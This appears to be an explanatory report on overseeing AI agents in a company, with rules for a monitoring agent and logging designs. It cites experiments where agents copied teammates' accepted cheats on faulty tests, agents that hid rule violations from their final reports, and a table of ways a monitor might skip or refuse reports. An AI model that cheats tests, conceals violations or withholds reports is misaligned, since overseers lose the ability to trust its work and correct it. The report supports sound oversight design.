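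Agents running one OpenAI model cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models reacted less strongly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat gave only limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. These agents could see a method that passed the tests, even if it was labelled as rejected.

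Failing to catch a violation may therefore harm the company more than the violation itself. If other agents can see that A leaked a record and nothing happened, they may do the same long before S has to suspend M at hour 26. It would be better to prevent the lapse, for instance by requiring a second check before anyone marks work as accepted. Warnings also work best early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted.

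Punishing lax overseers can make them stricter, but it doesn't stop agents from learning from a violation that an overseer has caught. The reviewer made only one mistake in 172 decisions, so a rule like R3 would have applied once, and agents copied the cheats anyway. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would reduce the copying.

Public penalties may have some effect. In another experiment, some agents also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. This reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. It isn't clear whether the reversal or the penalty made the difference, because the agents read about both in the same line.

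The experiments don't test R3 itself. In most of them, software assigned the labels automatically, and the AI reviewer never faced the threat of a penalty or received one for approving a cheat. The results therefore can't show whether such a threat would make reviewers more careful, or whether agents would cheat less after seeing a reviewer punished. Every task also involved a faulty test that made it impossible for honest agents to succeed. An agent that can do its job without leaking records has less reason to copy a leak.

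### Why the overseer broke the rule

R3 treats every missed report alike. Of M's 30 failures, 20 happened because M didn't notice the leak, and the other 10 may have had good reasons or bad ones. Slavkovik and colleagues propose sorting violations by the reason behind them before deciding on a response. They distinguish unintentional violations from four types of disobedience, by which they mean intentional violations. Applied to M and R2, the types might look like this:

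| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional violation | M didn't know that R2 also covered backup files. | A milder penalty and clearer instructions |
| Direct disobedience | M skips a report to save effort and hopes that nobody notices. | A sanction and a review of the monitoring |
| Justified exception | An intruder is reading S's inbox, so M holds the report back. | No sanction, but the violation stays on record |
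| Civil disobedience | M openly refuses to report transfers to auditors, argues that R1 should allow them, and accepts the penalty. | A sanction, and a note to those who review the rules |
| Trolling | M announces that it won't report, gives no reason, and wants the penalty. | A sanction, but no influence on the review of the rules |

A violation counts as direct disobedience by default, including when M offers an excuse that the evidence contradicts. Each violation gets exactly one type, and the system records any later change of type.

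This design separates the rules from the policy on penalties. M's violation of R2 stands even if someone waives the penalty, so a later rule that counts M's violations can still include it. The company could use the same separation in R3: "If M violates R2 and nobody has waived the penalty, S must suspend M within 2 hours."

S shouldn't grant these waivers unchecked, for the same reason that R3 shouldn't depend on S's own findings. The two hours may also be too short for a fair decision. If so, S could suspend M first and reinstate it if the excuse turns out to be valid.

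Slavkovik and colleagues assume the institution that classifies violations is infallible, leave appeals to future work, and haven't tested the design in practice. Much of the evidence about an agent's reasons comes from the agent itself, and an AI model can easily write a plausible excuse. Their design requires a recorded case for every observed event, but a leak that nobody observed won't produce one.

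### What to log

The agents' own accounts aren't enough to establish a violation. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models on office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. The agents often didn't disclose the violation in their final reports. The researchers instead identified violations from the logs of the agents' tools and the state of the server afterwards.

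The company should likewise take its record of each fact in the chain from a system that the agent in question doesn't control.

| What somebody may have to prove | What to record | Where to record it |
|---|---|---|
| A leaked a record. | The message, the record, the recipient and the time | Mail gateway |
| M had a duty to report it. | The version of R1 and R2 in force, with any exceptions | Rule archive |
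| M could have noticed the leak. | M's working hours, the messages it could open and those it reviewed | The software that runs M |
| M didn't report it in time. | Every message from M to S, with the times of sending and arrival | Mail server |
| S knew about M's failure. | The time at which S received an alert or an audit finding | Alert system or auditor |
| S didn't suspend M in time. | The time at which M lost its access, and the missed report that led to this | Access-control system |

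If the leak itself triggers R2, the third row isn't needed to prove a violation, but it helps explain one. The log should also show whether M had read the rule. Lee and colleagues found that when a rule was in an internal document and agents were told to keep working until they finished, 98.3% of violations happened after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. With such a record, it is hard to attribute a violation to the agent not having seen the rule. The same agents broke rules in documents about five times as often as rules the user stated in the task, so R2 should be in M's instructions as well as in a policy document.

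The fourth row requires proof that something didn't happen. An empty inbox isn't good evidence if somebody could have deleted a message or if the server was down. The mail server can record its own outages and number M's messages in sequence, so that a gap shows that one is missing.

M could also sign a daily statement that lists the messages it reviewed and the leaks it found. In the token system of Alechina and colleagues, agents sign each post, and the signature counts as a statement that the post follows the rules. M's signature would work similarly. If an auditor later finds a leak in a message that M listed as harmless, the statement shows that M reviewed the message and missed or concealed the leak. M would have to sign the statement every day, whatever anyone else had done, so this duty avoids the contradiction in R5.

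Auditors should record every message they check, even when they find nothing wrong. Without the total, nobody can tell whether seven missed reports came from checking a quarter of A's messages or all of them, so the estimate of M's failures could be wrong by a factor of four. The log should also mark test leaks, so that nobody later counts them as violations of R1.

Finally, the company should restrict who can read the log. An auditor needs the full message that A sent, but other agents don't, and a detailed description of a successful leak could teach them how to repeat it.
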